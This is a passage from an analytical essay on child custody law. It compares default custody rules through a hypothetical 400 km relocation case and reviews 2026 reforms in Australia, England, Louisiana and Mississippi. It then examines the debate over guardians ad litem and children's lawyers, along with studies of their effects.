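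Approximation lowers the stakes of arguments about past care, because five percentage points shift about 18 nights a year. Under the primary-caretaker preference, the same five points change nothing if the split was 70 to 30, but can decide who gets custody if it was 52 to 48. However, approximation gives almost every couple something to argue about, since each extra point brings a few more nights. A parent can still manipulate the result by building up a record of care before separating, or by counting only their own tasks.

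### A 70–30 split at 400 km

Suppose the parent who wants to relocate did 70% of the care while the family lived together, and the other did 30%. The primary-caretaker preference puts the child with the moving parent, but it doesn't settle whether that parent may take the child 400 km away. The approximation rule gives the other parent about 110 nights a year. If both parents live in the same town, four nights a fortnight comes close to that, at 104 nights a year.

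After the move, the nights have to come from weekends and holidays. In a year with 39 weeks of school and 13 weeks of holiday, alternate weekends of two nights each provide about 38 nights. The other 72 have to come from the 91 holiday nights, which leaves the moving parent with 19 holiday nights. The child would also travel about 15,000 km a year for the weekends alone. Without the weekends, all 91 holiday nights would make up only 25% of the year's nights.

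The total can therefore stay at 30% while the kind of care changes. A parent who used to handle homework and dentist appointments now has the child for nearly all the holidays, and the other parent, who did most of the work, has school nights and hardly any free time with the child.

Some kinds of care can't continue at a distance. For example, a parent may have collected the child every school day and looked after them for three and a half hours, but had no overnight stays after the separation. That is about 27% of the child's waking time outside school. A court would try to preserve a large share of care if it counted hours, but would find nothing to preserve if it counted nights.

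Refusing permission to move keeps the old care arrangement only if the parent who wants to move turns the job down. If that parent moves anyway, the child lives with the other parent, who did 30% of the care.

The American Law Institute dealt with this by adding a separate rule for relocation. A parent who has the clear majority of the child's time may take the child if the move has a valid purpose, the parent is acting in good faith, and the destination is reasonable for that purpose. A job offer would normally qualify as a valid purpose, so a parent who still has 70% of the time would probably get permission. But after the move, the other parent's 30% counts for much less than it did when both lived in the same town. West Virginia's version set the threshold at 70%, so an error of a few percentage points in measuring the parents' shares could decide the case.

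This rule is based on care since the separation, which may differ from care before it. If the parents agreed to share time equally after they split up, the moving parent can no longer rely on having provided 70% of the care during the marriage. A parent who foresees a move therefore has a reason to refuse the other parent extra time now, even if the child would enjoy it.

### Equal time

American fathers' groups want a presumption of joint physical custody, with equal time for each parent. Joint legal custody, by contrast, only gives both parents a say in major decisions. According to Scott and Emery, the typical bill would let a judge depart from equal time only on clear and convincing evidence that equal time was against the child's interests.

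A rule of equal time is attractive because the court needs to know almost nothing about the past, and neither parent becomes a visitor. But a parent who did 30% of the care gets 50% of the time, whether or not the child is used to that. Many states also reduce child support for a parent who has the child for a substantial part of the year, so a parent might ask for half the time to save money. Scott and Emery note that in many joint-custody families, the child gradually comes to live mainly with the mother. That change may be innocent and may suit the child, but the support order could still assume the original split.

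An eight-year-old can't attend two schools 400 km apart, so the move would make equal time impossible. A presumption of equal time therefore gives the parent who is staying a strong argument against the move. But if the law makes an exception when equal time isn't feasible, the moving parent can leave first and then point to the distance. A California bill, summarised by BillTrack50 (2026), would apply its presumption only if both parents lived within 25 miles of the child's primary school. The relocation is about ten times that distance, so the presumption would not apply after the move and the court would have to decide on some other basis.

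### Whatever the parents agree

Another way to avoid guessing is to leave the decision to the parents. Emery and Emery (2014), in *Who Knows What Is Best for Children?*, would end judicial review of parenting plans that both parents accept, unless there is a child-protection concern. They would also have courts enforce contracts between parents and turn away trivial disputes. American courts already refuse to settle disagreements between married parents about how to raise their children, and Emery and Emery see little reason to treat separated parents so differently.

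Under a consent rule, the child moves if the other parent agrees, and nobody has to predict how the move will go. But a parent can consent because of fear, exhaustion or bad information. Emery and Emery's account of mediation in California shows how pressure can raise the settlement rate. In Los Angeles, where mediation was confidential, 55% of disputing parents reached an agreement. In San Francisco, mediators could make recommendations to the judge and tell a reluctant parent what the recommendation would be. A judge there reported going from between five and fifteen custody cases a day to five in the following year. Emery and Emery prefer confidential mediation.

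Deferring to parents' agreements also requires a second rule for parents who don't agree, and that rule affects the bargaining. If the Institute's relocation rule applied, a moving parent with 70% of the time would have little reason to offer the other parent generous holiday time. A presumption of equal time would put the other parent in the stronger position. The same parents could reach quite different agreements about the same child depending on which rule applied, and each would count as what the parents thought best.

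### Psychological parents and coin tosses

Joseph Goldstein, Anna Freud and Albert Solnit proposed the *least detrimental alternative* in *Beyond the Best Interests of the Child* (1973). They chose the phrase to remind courts that a child in a custody dispute has already suffered a loss and may have no really good option left. They wanted the child to have an unbroken relationship with a psychological parent, an adult who meets the child's emotional needs through daily care. Buss notes that they thought infants and toddlers could lose their emotional connection with an absent parent within days.

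This approach favours whoever has the child now, and rewards delay. A parent who keeps a toddler away from the other parent for a year can argue that the child's bond with that parent has gone. It also gives no clear answer for an eight-year-old who sees both parents every week and is probably attached to both. Mnookin thought it was no better than the best-interests standard and helped only in the easy case where one adult was a psychological stranger to the child. But once a court had chosen a custodian, Goldstein, Freud and Solnit would have let that person decide even whether the other parent could visit, so the custodian in the relocation case would be free to leave.

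They also suggested drawing lots between two equally acceptable psychological parents. Elster discussed tossing a coin between fit parents as a serious alternative to a long inquiry. A toss treats the parents equally, and neither has to prove that the other is worse. In the relocation case, the child would have an even chance of moving.

On the earlier figures, staying is worth 55 to the child and moving is worth between 50 and 60, depending on how likely the move is to go well. A coin toss therefore leaves the child at most 2.5 points worse off on average than always choosing the better option. If a court fight harms the child by more than that, a coin toss is better for the child than even a judge who never makes a mistake.

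Deciding custody by coin toss would give a parent with almost no chance in front of a judge a 50% chance, and that parent could threaten to ask for the toss unless the other gave up some money. Mnookin expected people to find judicial coin-tossing repellent, partly because a hearing lets the parents take part and expresses society's concern for the child. Houlgate (1987), in *Divorce Child Custody Disputes*, treated the choice between a discretionary standard and an arbitrary assignment as a dilemma, and looked for rules that would be automatic without being arbitrary. A rule based on past care seems the best candidate, since it needs little judgement but still relates to the child.

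### Children whom the rule doesn't fit

The main objection to all these rules is that they fit some children badly. For example, a parent who did 70% of the care may now be seriously ill, and a judge applying a strict rule would have to ignore the illness. Scott and Emery cite an Iowa court that mentioned approximation approvingly but criticised it for preventing judges from considering anything except past care.

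Supporters of rules reply that open-ended litigation and uncertainty hurt children too. Either side can be right, depending on how much is at stake. Let r be the chance that the rule picks the worse option, e the chance that a judge does, M the child's loss from the worse option, and c the harm the court fight does to the child. The rule is better for the child when (r − e)M is less than c.

If the rule is wrong 40% of the time and the judge 25%, and a wrong choice harms the child by 5 points, the judge's greater accuracy prevents an average of 0.75 points of harm. Even a short court fight could do that much harm. If a wrong choice does 60 points of harm because one home is dangerous, the same difference in accuracy prevents an average of 9 points, and a careful inquiry is much easier to justify. A rule therefore makes most sense for choosing between two decent homes.

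The calculation assumes that the rule prevents the fight, but it may not. Buss points out that an unpredictable standard might scare parents into settling. A clear rule can also lead parents to fight over its exceptions instead. Scott and Emery cite research by Margaret Brinig that found more domestic-violence claims where the law endorsed substantial contact with both parents. Some of those claims may be tactical, but others may come from victims who previously didn't need to raise the abuse because the default protected them.

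### Domestic abuse as the test

Every one of these defaults can be dangerous when one parent is violent. Equal time gives the violent parent half the child's time and regular contact with the other parent. Approximation preserves whatever share of care the violent parent had before, and a coin toss can give that parent custody. Deference to agreement does not protect a victim who agreed out of fear, and a child can be attached to a parent who frightens them. The primary-caretaker preference protects the child if the victim did most of the care, but fails if the abuser did most of it or kept the victim from doing it.

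All these rules therefore need an exception for abuse. Scott and Emery say that more than half of American states have a presumption against giving custody to an abusive parent, and would keep that presumption under approximation. Abuse can be hard to prove. The violence may have left no injuries that needed treatment, and the victim may have told nobody, so the court often has only one parent's word against the other's.

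Scott and Emery cite studies that found domestic-violence allegations in roughly three quarters of custody disputes. In the study they consider most careful, about half the abuse claims against fathers had some support from police records, witnesses, medical reports or experts. The other claims may still have been true, since abuse can leave no record. Researchers also distinguish a long pattern of intimidation from a single blow during the break-up by someone with no history of violence. Parents in the middle of a divorce may remember a single blow as part of a long pattern.

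Whether a default does better than careful judgement of every case depends on how reliably the court detects dangerous families. Suppose the default spares each child in an ordinary family 2 points of conflict, but a child in a dangerous family suffers 60 points of harm if nobody notices the danger. If 5 families in 100 are dangerous, the default gains 190 points across the other 95 and could lose up to 300. It does better overall only if the court detects at least 37% of the dangerous families. If 10 in 100 are dangerous, the court must detect at least 70%. Adding up points may also overstate the case for the default, because many people wouldn't accept a child's serious injury in exchange for slightly less conflict for everyone else.

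Requiring stronger proof of abuse protects more innocent parents but misses more dangerous ones. A state that combines a strong presumption of equal time with a demanding standard of proof for abuse therefore takes a bigger risk than one that adopts either alone.

### The law in 2026

Australia and England are moving away from presumptions in favour of both parents, while several American states are strengthening theirs.

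Australia's 2006 law presumed that parents should have equal shared responsibility for major decisions, such as schooling and health care, unless there were reasonable grounds to believe that a parent had been abusive or violent. A judge who applied this presumption had to consider equal time, though the law didn't presume it. In an abstract published by Law and Contemporary Problems, Bruce Smyth reports a spike in high-conflict cases soon after the change. Later data suggested that shared time had declined slightly and was increasingly used by cooperative parents. That is some reason to think equal time works best for parents who would choose it without a presumption.

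The Family Law Amendment Act 2023, most of which took effect on 6 May 2024, repealed both the presumption and the duty to consider equal time. Judges now apply a shorter list of factors, including the safety of the child and the child's carers, the child's views and needs, and the benefit of a relationship with both parents where that is safe. A court can still order equal time.

In England and Wales, Parliament added a presumption of parental involvement to the Children Act in 2014. Courts presume, "unless the contrary is shown", that each parent's involvement will further the child's welfare (quoted in Greens Solicitors' *A New Era for Parental Involvement in Children Proceedings*). The presumption covers only parents who can be involved without putting the child at risk. Involvement can be indirect, such as letters, and the Act doesn't require any particular division of time. In the relocation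 case, school holidays and video calls would satisfy the presumption, so it gives the parent who is staying much less help than an American presumption of equal time would.

Clause 17 of the Courts and Tribunals Bill would repeal the presumption of involvement of both parents. The UK Government's *Government moves to protect children from abusive parents* describes the replacement as an open-minded inquiry into the child's best interests. A government review found that the presumption contributed to a perceived "pro-contact culture", according to The Transparency Project's *The repeal of the presumption of involvement of both parents* (2026). Claire Throssell, whose two sons were killed by their abusive father after a family court had authorised contact, led the campaign for repeal. Critics of the repeal say that judges can already set the presumption aside and often build in safeguards,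 the Law Gazette reports.

The bill passed its third reading in the House of Commons on 13 October 2026. JUSTICE published a briefing for the report stage in the House of Lords in November, so the repeal was close to becoming law. In *Repeal of the presumption of parental involvement* (2026), the Transparency Project doesn't expect a dramatic change in decisions, because judges had already been citing the presumption less often.

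Louisiana's Act 605 took effect on 1 August 2026. St. Mary Now's *Law changes way child custody is determined* reports that physical custody now "shall be shared equally" unless a court finds that this isn't feasible or isn't in the child's best interest. The previous law used "should" instead of "shall". Mississippi adopted a presumption of equal time, effective July 2026. *Mississippi Makes 50-50 Joint Custody the Standard in July 2026* (Jimenez, 2026) reports an exception where a court finds a history of family violence more likely than not. Judges there previously weighed twelve factors with no default division of time, according to Divorce.law (2026), and now a parent who wants an unequal split has to prove the case for it.

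Florida adopted a similar presumption in 2023, following Arkansas and West Virginia, according to *Florida Joins the Equal Shared Parenting Club* (2023) by the National Parents Organization, which campaigns for these laws. West Virginia has therefore tried the primary-caretaker preference, approximation and equal time within about forty years. Louisiana's legislature passed Act 605 unanimously, which suggests that the political deadlock Scott and Emery described in 2014 has eased in at least some states.

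### Defaults for an adviser

An adviser to one parent can't impose a custody rule, but can use a default the same way. In the relocation case, a sensible default is to keep the child's present arrangement until the other parent agrees to the move or a court allows it. To apply it, the adviser only needs to know what the arrangement is and whether anyone is in danger, and doesn't have to predict how the move will turn out.

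This default doesn't imply that the move is a mistake. The parent can still argue for permission, and can ask the court for an early decision if the job can't be delayed. Waiting usually means a delay of a few months for the child, whereas changing schools and then changing back could do much more harm.

The adviser has to look for the exception before applying the default. A parent who is escaping violence could be in danger if the other parent learns of the plan or the new address. The parent may not mention the violence when asking for help with a letter, and may not think of threats or constant monitoring as abuse. The adviser can ask whether the parent or child is afraid of anyone and whether there are any court orders. The answers may be incomplete or untrue, but an adviser who never asks will learn of the violence only if the parent volunteers it.

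An adviser also has to know which legal default applies. An assistant that relies on outdated material might tell an Australian parent that the court will presume equal shared responsibility, or a Mississippi parent that there is no default division of time. Either mistake could change what that parent demands from the other, and the child would live under the resulting agreement.

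## Who should speak for the child

A custody judge hears mostly from two adults who want opposite things. If neither of them mentions that the child dreads changing schools, the judge may decide without knowing it. Many courts can therefore appoint another adult to speak for the child, but lawyers have never agreed whether that adult should argue for what the child wants, what would be good for the child, or neither.

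### Four versions of the job

Suppose the court in the relocation case appoints an adult to speak for the eight-year-old. The child says they don't want to leave their best friend or lose the weekly visits, and mentions that the parent who is staying sometimes cries when a visit ends. The child's teacher thinks a fresh start might help. After a few weeks, the adult privately concludes that the move would be good for the child.

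A *best-interests representative*, whom American lawyers often call a guardian ad litem, would argue for the move. The representative would normally tell the judge that the child objects, but wouldn't be bound by the objection.

A *client-directed lawyer* would argue against the move. The lawyer could first explain the likely consequences to the child and try to change the child's mind, but the child would decide which position the lawyer took. The lawyer would also keep the crying confidential unless the child agreed to share it.

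A court investigator, such as a Cafcass officer or a custody evaluator, would interview everyone and write a report. The investigator has no client, so the child can't count on confidentiality. But both parents can usually read the report and question the investigator.

A lawyer who presents facts but takes no position would make sure the judge heard about the friend, the visits, the teacher's opinion and the child's objection. This lawyer might call a witness whom both parents would prefer to leave out.

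Courts often mix these jobs up. *Guardians ad Litem in Private Custody Litigation* (Ducote, 2002) gives American examples. A Florida appeal court described guardians as representatives of children but said they must not act as advocates. An Illinois training manual permitted guardians to offer the court a personal opinion that wasn't based on the evidence. A parent or child who meets a guardian may not know which job that person is doing.

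### Deciding as the child would

Lawyers for adults who can no longer decide for themselves sometimes use *substituted judgment*, which means making the choice the client would make if able. If a woman with dementia spent forty years refusing to leave her village, her lawyer has good evidence that she would reject a better care home in the city.

Guggenheim (1996), in *A Paradigm for Determining the Role of Counsel for Children*, argued that this method has little meaning for young children because they haven't lived long enough to form or reveal adult values. A draft American rule directed lawyers to pursue what a young client would want if capable of rational judgment. Guggenheim called that "an invitation to take a Rorschach Test" because lawyers would mostly be looking at their own values.

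It's also unclear which version of the child the lawyer should imagine. An eight-year-old who could reason like an adult might care much less about one friend, or might not. If the lawyer imagines the adult this child will become, the answer depends on the decision itself. A child who moves may grow up attached to the new city and glad to have gone, but might have been equally glad to have stayed. Joel Feinberg described this circularity in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) and proposed keeping as many options open as possible until the child is old enough to choose. That is a good argument against taking a child out of school at ten, but it doesn't settle the relocation case, because both homes leave plenty of options open.

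Substituted judgment works better for narrower questions. If the child has come home early from every sleepover for two years, a lawyer can reasonably infer that five weeks away in the summer would be hard at first. The lawyer can suggest starting with two weeks without a theory of what the child will value as an adult.

Some reformers still want lawyers to work out what a child would decide if able, and argue for that. Atwood's *Representing Children Who Can't or Won't Direct Counsel* (2011) describes a model act, proposed within the American Bar Association for abuse and neglect cases, that would require this when a child couldn't direct the lawyer.

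Some lawyers use nearly the same phrase, "substitute judgment", to mean replacing a child's decision with their own, as the Women's Bar Association of the State of New York does in *The Attorney for the Childs Dilemma When to Substitute Judgment* (2025). New York's court rules generally tell a child's lawyer to follow the child's wishes. The lawyer may depart from them if the child can't make a considered judgment, or if following them would probably expose the child to a substantial risk of imminent, serious harm. Wanting to stay near a best friend creates no such risk, so a New York lawyer who thought this eight-year-old capable of a considered judgment would have to oppose the move.

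### Guggenheim's objection

Guggenheim argues that an adult's lawyer takes instructions because adults have a right to run their own lives, and a lawyer who ignored their instructions would be taking that right away. He concludes that a child's lawyer should look at what rights the law gives the child in that type of case.

Children accused of crimes have had a right to remain silent since the US Supreme Court decided *In re Gault* in 1967, so they can make the state prove its case, and their lawyers must follow that choice. Children in custody cases have no right to control the outcome. In 1996, no American state treated the preference of a child under 14 as more than one factor among many, so a skilled lawyer who fights for that preference is likely to give it more influence than the legislature intended. Guggenheim argued in 1984 that seven-year-olds should direct their lawyers in every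 kind of proceeding, but in 1996 he called this an error.

He then asked whether the lawyer should argue for the child's best interests instead. In his invented example, a law presumes that every child belongs in an advanced class unless the school board proves otherwise, and the board refuses a place to eight-year-old Jodi. If her lawyer believes that advanced classes are bad for young children, the lawyer might side with the board, and nobody at the hearing would defend the legal presumption in her favor. Guggenheim thought the lawyer should make the board prove its case and keep personal views about education out of it.

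The custody version is harder because the best-interests standard doesn't presume any particular result. In Guggenheim's view, the only right it gives a child is to have a judge try in good faith to decide what is best. A representative who argues for a personal view of the answer creates the following problem:

1. The facts often don't settle which arrangement is best, so two careful representatives can reach opposite conclusions about the same child.
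2. It is largely a matter of chance which representative a family gets.
3. The judge is likely to give the representative's view extra weight, because the representative speaks in the child's name and wants nothing for themselves.
4. The result then depends partly on that person's values, attitude to risk and liking for one parent, which the parents can't properly examine.
5. Nothing about the appointment makes the representative more likely than the judge to be right.

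Like the two judges in the earlier example, two representatives can argue for opposite results without either being mistaken about the family. They can agree on how likely the move is to go well while one values the good outcome more highly.

Now suppose the judge adopts the representative's view in 60% of close cases and decides the rest alone, allowing half of those moves. A child whose representative supports the move has an 80% chance of moving (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), compared with 20% if the representative opposes it. If the two kinds of representative are equally common, half of these children move, the same share as if judges decided every case alone. The court's overall figures would therefore look normal, even though many individual outcomes would depend on which representative the child got from the appointment list.

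Judges are also assigned largely by chance and have their own values. But the law gives the judge the power to decide and usually requires the judge to give reasons, which a parent can challenge on appeal. The representative's influence is much harder to see. Guggenheim was particularly worried about a lawyer who investigates the family, reaches a conclusion and then argues for it, because the parents can't cross-examine the lawyer about how the lawyer reached it.

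He preferred the lawyer who presents facts without taking a position on the outcome. Such a lawyer would find evidence that the judge would otherwise miss, protect the child from the litigation, keep the case moving and encourage the parents to settle. Different lawyers would then at least be trying to do the same thing.

This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A lawyer can't present every fact about a child's life, and one who favors the move may spend longer with the teacher than with the best friend's parents. The judge may also find it harder to allow for this bias than for bias in an open recommendation.

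### Replies to Guggenheim

The most practical reply is that somebody has to find the facts neither parent mentions. Atwood argues that a child's lawyer can help bring in evidence, sharpen the issues and show the court how the child sees the dispute.

Whether this justifies a recommendation depends on what the representative knows that the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge deciding alone picks the better option in 60% of cases. With a representative, the judge adopts the representative's view in 60% of cases and decides the rest alone. If the representative is right 70% of the time, the judge's overall accuracy rises to 66%. If the representative is right 55% of the time, it falls to 57%. A representative who has spent ten hours with the family may well make better predictions than the judge, but has no better claim to know how much weekly visits matter compared with a better school.

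Guggenheim could answer that the representative should simply tell the judge what those ten hours revealed. Some of it will be hard to pass on, such as the way the child goes quiet whenever the new city comes up. An experienced person might rightly be influenced by that. But a parent can't challenge that kind of impression, so this reply and the objection are partly about the same thing.

A representative can also act as a check on both parents, for example by objecting when they trade money for consent at the child's expense. But this check is limited because, as Guggenheim notes, parents can settle at any point before judgment without a judge deciding what is best for the child.

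The remaining reply is that the child has a claim to be heard, even if that doesn't improve the decision. *Due Process for Children*, an early American law-review note, argues that every custody case has serious consequences for the child, so every child should have a right to be heard through counsel. The Center for Children's *Preliminary Toolkit Counsel for Children* (2026) notes that in *Gault* the Supreme Court rejected the idea that parents, probation officers and judges could protect the child well enough without a lawyer, and uses this to argue for lawyers for abused and neglected children. The argument is stronger there than in a dispute between two parents, because the state is taking custody of the child.

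Guggenheim accepted that the judge should know what the child wants where the law makes it relevant. He objected to having a lawyer press for it because "advocacy is not moderated by a rheostat", meaning that lawyers aren't trained to argue for something just a little. But each parent may have a lawyer arguing as hard as possible, so a child's view that reaches the judge as one neutral sentence in a long file could easily receive less weight than it should under the law. The judge could also be told to remember that the child's lawyer is an advocate, as judges do with everyone else's lawyer.

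### Children who can't or won't choose

A client-directed lawyer can represent a child only if the child can give instructions. Atwood points out that first marriages that end in divorce last about eight years on average, so many of the children involved are young enough that their capacity to instruct a lawyer is in doubt. Other children are able to choose but don't want to. An eight-year-old who loves both parents may say "I don't mind" because any other answer would feel like a betrayal.

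Atwood argues that children who can't or won't take a position still benefit from a lawyer who represents their best interests. Even for a baby, the lawyer can use witnesses and documents to show the court what the child's life is like, and can act to protect the child during the case. But Atwood would not let a lawyer override clear instructions from a child who is capable of giving them.

This seems right about the child who won't choose. A lawyer who keeps pressing that child for instructions could do the harm the appointment is supposed to prevent. It is a weaker answer to Guggenheim, because in these cases the lawyer's own values can most influence the representation. Atwood acknowledges the risk of paternalistic, value-laden representation. She replies that lawyers already have to make protective judgments for adults who lack capacity, and that strict obedience to clients is a questionable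 ideal even for adults, citing Luban, Simon and Wasserstrom among others.

Someone also has to decide whether the child is capable. In Maryland, a lawyer appointed to argue for the child's wishes assesses whether the child has "considered judgment" and can ask to become a best-interests lawyer if the child lacks it. This is sensible in principle, but a lawyer who dislikes the child's answer has an incentive to find the child incapable. A useful test is whether the lawyer would have had the same doubts if the eight-year-old had wanted to move.

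Even a capable child may not understand what the lawyer is for. *You're My What?* (Buss, 1996) examines how children misperceive their lawyers' roles. *Confronting Developmental Barriers to the Empowerment of Child Clients* (Buss, 1999) examines how a child's stage of development can hinder a lawyer's attempt to give the child more power.

An eight-year-old can easily misunderstand a representative's role. Adults often ask children what they want and then decide for themselves, so a child may not expect a lawyer to follow their instructions. The child may give the answer the lawyer seems to want, or one a parent suggested, and the lawyer will then argue hard for an instruction the child never meant to give. With a best-interests representative, the more likely mistake is to think that the conversation is secret. The child may describe a parent crying, for example, without realizing that the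 parent could read about it a month later.

A single explanation may not fix this. The lawyer could ask the child to explain the lawyer's job in their own words, return to the question on another day, and see the child after time with each parent. If the child's answer changes depending on which parent brought them, the lawyer has learned something about the pressure on the child but not much about what the child wants.

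### The treaty and the professional standards

Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which every UN member except the United States has ratified, makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" in all actions concerning children, including those of courts. This standard is weaker than the English rule that the child's welfare is paramount, and leaves some room for Elster's concern about fairness to parents.

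Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child gives children who can form their own views the right to express them freely in all matters affecting them, and to have those views given due weight according to their age and maturity. In court proceedings, a child must have a chance to be heard, directly or through a representative or appropriate body. In its General Comment No. 12 (2009), the UN committee that monitors the treaty discouraged states from setting a minimum age for this right and stressed that a representative must convey the child's views correctly.

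If the child has views, the Convention therefore requires more than a guardian's opinion about what is best, but it doesn't require a lawyer who follows the child's instructions. A judge who spent half an hour with the eight-year-old and took their objection seriously could satisfy Article 12 without appointing anyone.

The American Bar Association's 2003 custody standards define two kinds of lawyer for children. The "child's attorney" has an ordinary lawyer-client relationship with the child. The "best interests attorney" provides independent legal services to protect the child's interests and isn't bound by the child's directions. Atwood notes that neither may testify, file a report or make a recommendation as a witness would. Both have to argue from evidence, which partly answers Guggenheim's complaint about hidden reasoning. Iowa's court rules (Iowa Legislature, 2024) also cover lawyers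 who act as advocates for children "or their interests", and the ordinary rules of professional conduct take priority if the two sets of rules conflict.

The American Academy of Matrimonial Lawyers' 1995 standards, which Guggenheim helped to draft, presumed that children under 12 couldn't direct a lawyer, and gave them a lawyer who presented facts and took no side. The 2009 version dropped this role. A child's lawyer should now argue only for what the child wants, and should try to refuse the appointment if the child can't give directions. The Academy also advises courts to appoint a lawyer only when both parents ask for one, or when the court wants the child's aims to be a prominent basis for the result. Atwood says the Academy based this approach on its view of a lawyer's proper role, not on a belief in children's rights.

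In Australia, the Family Law Act 1975 requires an Independent Children's Lawyer to form an independent view of the child's best interests from the available evidence and act on it. The lawyer is not the child's legal representative and doesn't have to follow the child's instructions, but must put any views the child expresses fully before the court. Since May 2024, the lawyer has also had to meet the child and offer them a chance to express views, unless the child is under five, the child doesn't want to take part, or there are exceptional circumstances, such as a risk of harm that nobody can safely manage.

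| Text | What the representative argues for | An eight-year-old who can't or won't choose |
|---|---|---|
| ABA 2003, child's attorney | What the child wants | The lawyer can ask for a best interests attorney |
| ABA 2003, best interests attorney | The lawyer's view of what is best | Same role |
| Academy 1995 | No outcome, if the child is too young to direct the lawyer | Same role |
| Academy 2009 | What the child wants | The lawyer should try to refuse the appointment |
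| Australia | The lawyer's view of what is best, while reporting the child's views | Same role |

Attempts to settle the argument in the United States have gone badly. In 2006 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, approved an act that allowed both client-directed and best-interests lawyers, with Atwood as its reporter. The commission withdrew the act from consideration by the American Bar Association after a heated dispute there. Guggenheim (2009), in *The AAML's Revised Standards for the Representation of Children*, credits the defeat to children's rights advocates. He and Atwood are both defending texts they worked on.

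As of 2010, most states' laws still allowed best-interests representation, and judges appear to like it. Guggenheim thinks judges like being told what to do because it makes their job easier. Atwood thinks judges and legislators feel responsible for protecting children. Both could be true, but judges' approval doesn't show whether children are better off.

### Ducote's case for abolition

Guggenheim's objection applies even to a skilled and conscientious representative. Ducote was more concerned with the representatives courts actually appoint, and wanted to abolish guardians ad litem in disputes between parents. He argued that nobody had defined their role or documented a benefit. He also argued that they take over the judge's job, intrude on parents, cost too much, often argue against a child's safety in abuse cases, and are accountable to no one.

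Ducote describes some alarming cases. In Minnesota, a court asked a guardian to look into visits, and she produced a full report on custody six days before the trial. The appeals court didn't object, and noted that the trial judge had given the report considerable weight. In Wisconsin, a guardian got two girls placed with their father despite evidence that he had molested them, and he abused them again. When the girls sued, the court held that the guardian was immune. Ducote also mentions guardians' fees of more than $20,000, which parents have to pay.

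He quotes Alanna Krause, who wrote at 16 about her parents' nine-year custody case in California. She said her appointed lawyer ignored her reports of abuse and tried to convince her she wanted to live with her father. She wrote to the judge and called the judge's office, but couldn't replace the lawyer or speak in court herself. She wrote that it was like watching "from the wrong side of soundproof glass". After she ran away at 13, another court returned her to her mother.

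Ducote represents parents who are trying to protect their children from abuse, and he chose these cases to support his argument. He cites an estimate that American courts were appointing more than 57,000 guardians a year in custody cases, so even dozens of terrible cases can't show how often guardians fail. The official reviews he cites are better evidence. A Massachusetts Senate committee reported in 2001 that guardians frequently left children unprotected from documented abuse, and a Minnesota audit in 1995 described complaints of bias, poor training and weak oversight.

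Ducote also argues that guardians are superfluous, because evidence that matches what a parent has already told the court adds nothing. But a judge who has heard two parents contradict each other about a child's nightmares may learn a great deal when a third person with no stake confirms one account. Ducote's argument is stronger when the guardian offers only an opinion, as in a South Carolina case where the guardian's recommendation began, "I think based on what I know so far."

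Some children would still have help after abolition. Ducote supports lawyers who argue for a child's wishes, and would use the savings to pay for lawyers for poor parents, more judges and better training about abuse. That would help a teenager like Krause a lot, but it would help a baby much less.

One of his own examples supports letting someone contradict the guardian more than it supports his proposal for client-directed lawyers. In a Connecticut case, a three-year-old boy with developmental delays had both a guardian and an attorney. The guardian wanted him to live with his mother, although the court found that her fiancé had broken the boy's leg and that she had helped to hide it. The boy's attorney disagreed, called witnesses and won, and the boy went to live with his grandmother. He presumably didn't direct the attorney, who must have formed a view of what was best for him.

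### Information, voice and judgment

Much of this argument is easier to follow if we separate the kinds of statement a representative makes to the court. "The child has had stomach aches before school since September" is information. "The child wants to stay near their friend" reports the child's wishes. "The child should stay" is the representative's judgment. Each can be wrong in a different way, so each needs a different form of accountability.

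The parents should know who supplied information about the child, such as the report of stomach aches, and be able to question that person. Courts have sometimes made this harder while trying to help. In 1998, Wyoming's Supreme Court held that a lawyer acting as guardian couldn't testify as a fact witness but could give recommendations in closing argument. Ducote objected that this let the guardian influence the judge without facing cross-examination.

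An account of the child's views needs to be accurate, and the child is the best person to check it. A representative can write down what the child said, read it back and ask whether anything is wrong or missing. The child also needs a way to tell the court that the representative has misrepresented them, which Krause didn't have. Asking a parent to confirm the child's wishes is a poor substitute, because the parent may be the reason the child said something else.

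A representative who makes a judgment should give reasons that someone else can reject. If the representative says that the child should stay because weekly visits matter more than a better school, the judge can accept the representative's findings about the visits and still disagree about their importance. The representative should also describe their training and say what they didn't look into. If the representative is immune from being sued, as in the Wisconsin case, the court that appointed them has to be willing to investigate complaints and remove people who do the job badly.

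One person can do all of this, but the child may lose trust in a representative who is open with the parents. If the remark about the crying parent goes into a report, the judge learns something that may matter, but the parent also finds out that the child said it. Before asking any questions, the representative should tell the child which answers the parents might read, even if the child then says less.

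## What happens when the child is represented or heard

The argument over who should speak for the child depends partly on questions that research can test, such as whether a lawyer changes what happens to a child and whether parents agree to different terms after hearing what their child thinks. The best studies of children's lawyers come from child protection cases, where the state suspects abuse or neglect and may already have taken the child from home. The best studies of disputes between parents are about mediation.

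### Lawyers in child protection cases

American child protection agencies aim for "permanency", which means that a child leaves foster care for a lasting home with family, a guardian or adoptive parents. *Expediting Permanency* (Zinn and Slowriver, 2008) evaluated a legal aid project in Palm Beach County, Florida, which began in 2001 and represented children under three who were entering care. Children with a project lawyer reached permanency at 1.38 times the rate of a comparison group according to state records, and 1.59 times according to court files. The gain came from more adoptions and long-term custody orders, and the rate at which children returned to their parents wasn't significantly lower. The net cost was as little as $32 for each extra day of permanency.

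The comparison children were those the project couldn't serve because of a legal conflict. This is better than comparing families who sought a lawyer with families who didn't, but legal conflicts don't occur at random. If the legal aid society had already acted for a parent in another case, for example, that family might differ from the others in ways that also affect how long a child stays in care.

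Orlebeke, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the QIC-ChildRep Best Practices Model Training for Attorneys Representing Children*, randomly assigned 264 children's lawyers in Georgia and Washington State to two groups. One group had two days of training, followed by about two and a half years of coaching and group meetings, on skills such as understanding the child's world, assessing safety and developing a theory of the case. The other group carried on as usual. Courts received a rota that alternated trained and untrained lawyers, and the lawyers represented 4,274 children during the study.

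Every child in the study had a lawyer at some point, so the trial shows the effect of training lawyers, not of having one. The main results are hazard ratios, which compare how quickly children in the two groups left care for a permanent home. A ratio above 1 means that children whose lawyers received the training left faster.

| Time since entering care | Washington | Georgia |
|---|---|---|
| Up to three years | 1.16 (p = 0.30) | 1.17 (p = 0.20) |
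| First six months | 1.40 (p = 0.03) | 1.20 (p = 0.20) |
| Six months to three years | 1.02 (p = 0.89) | 1.15 (p = 0.28) |

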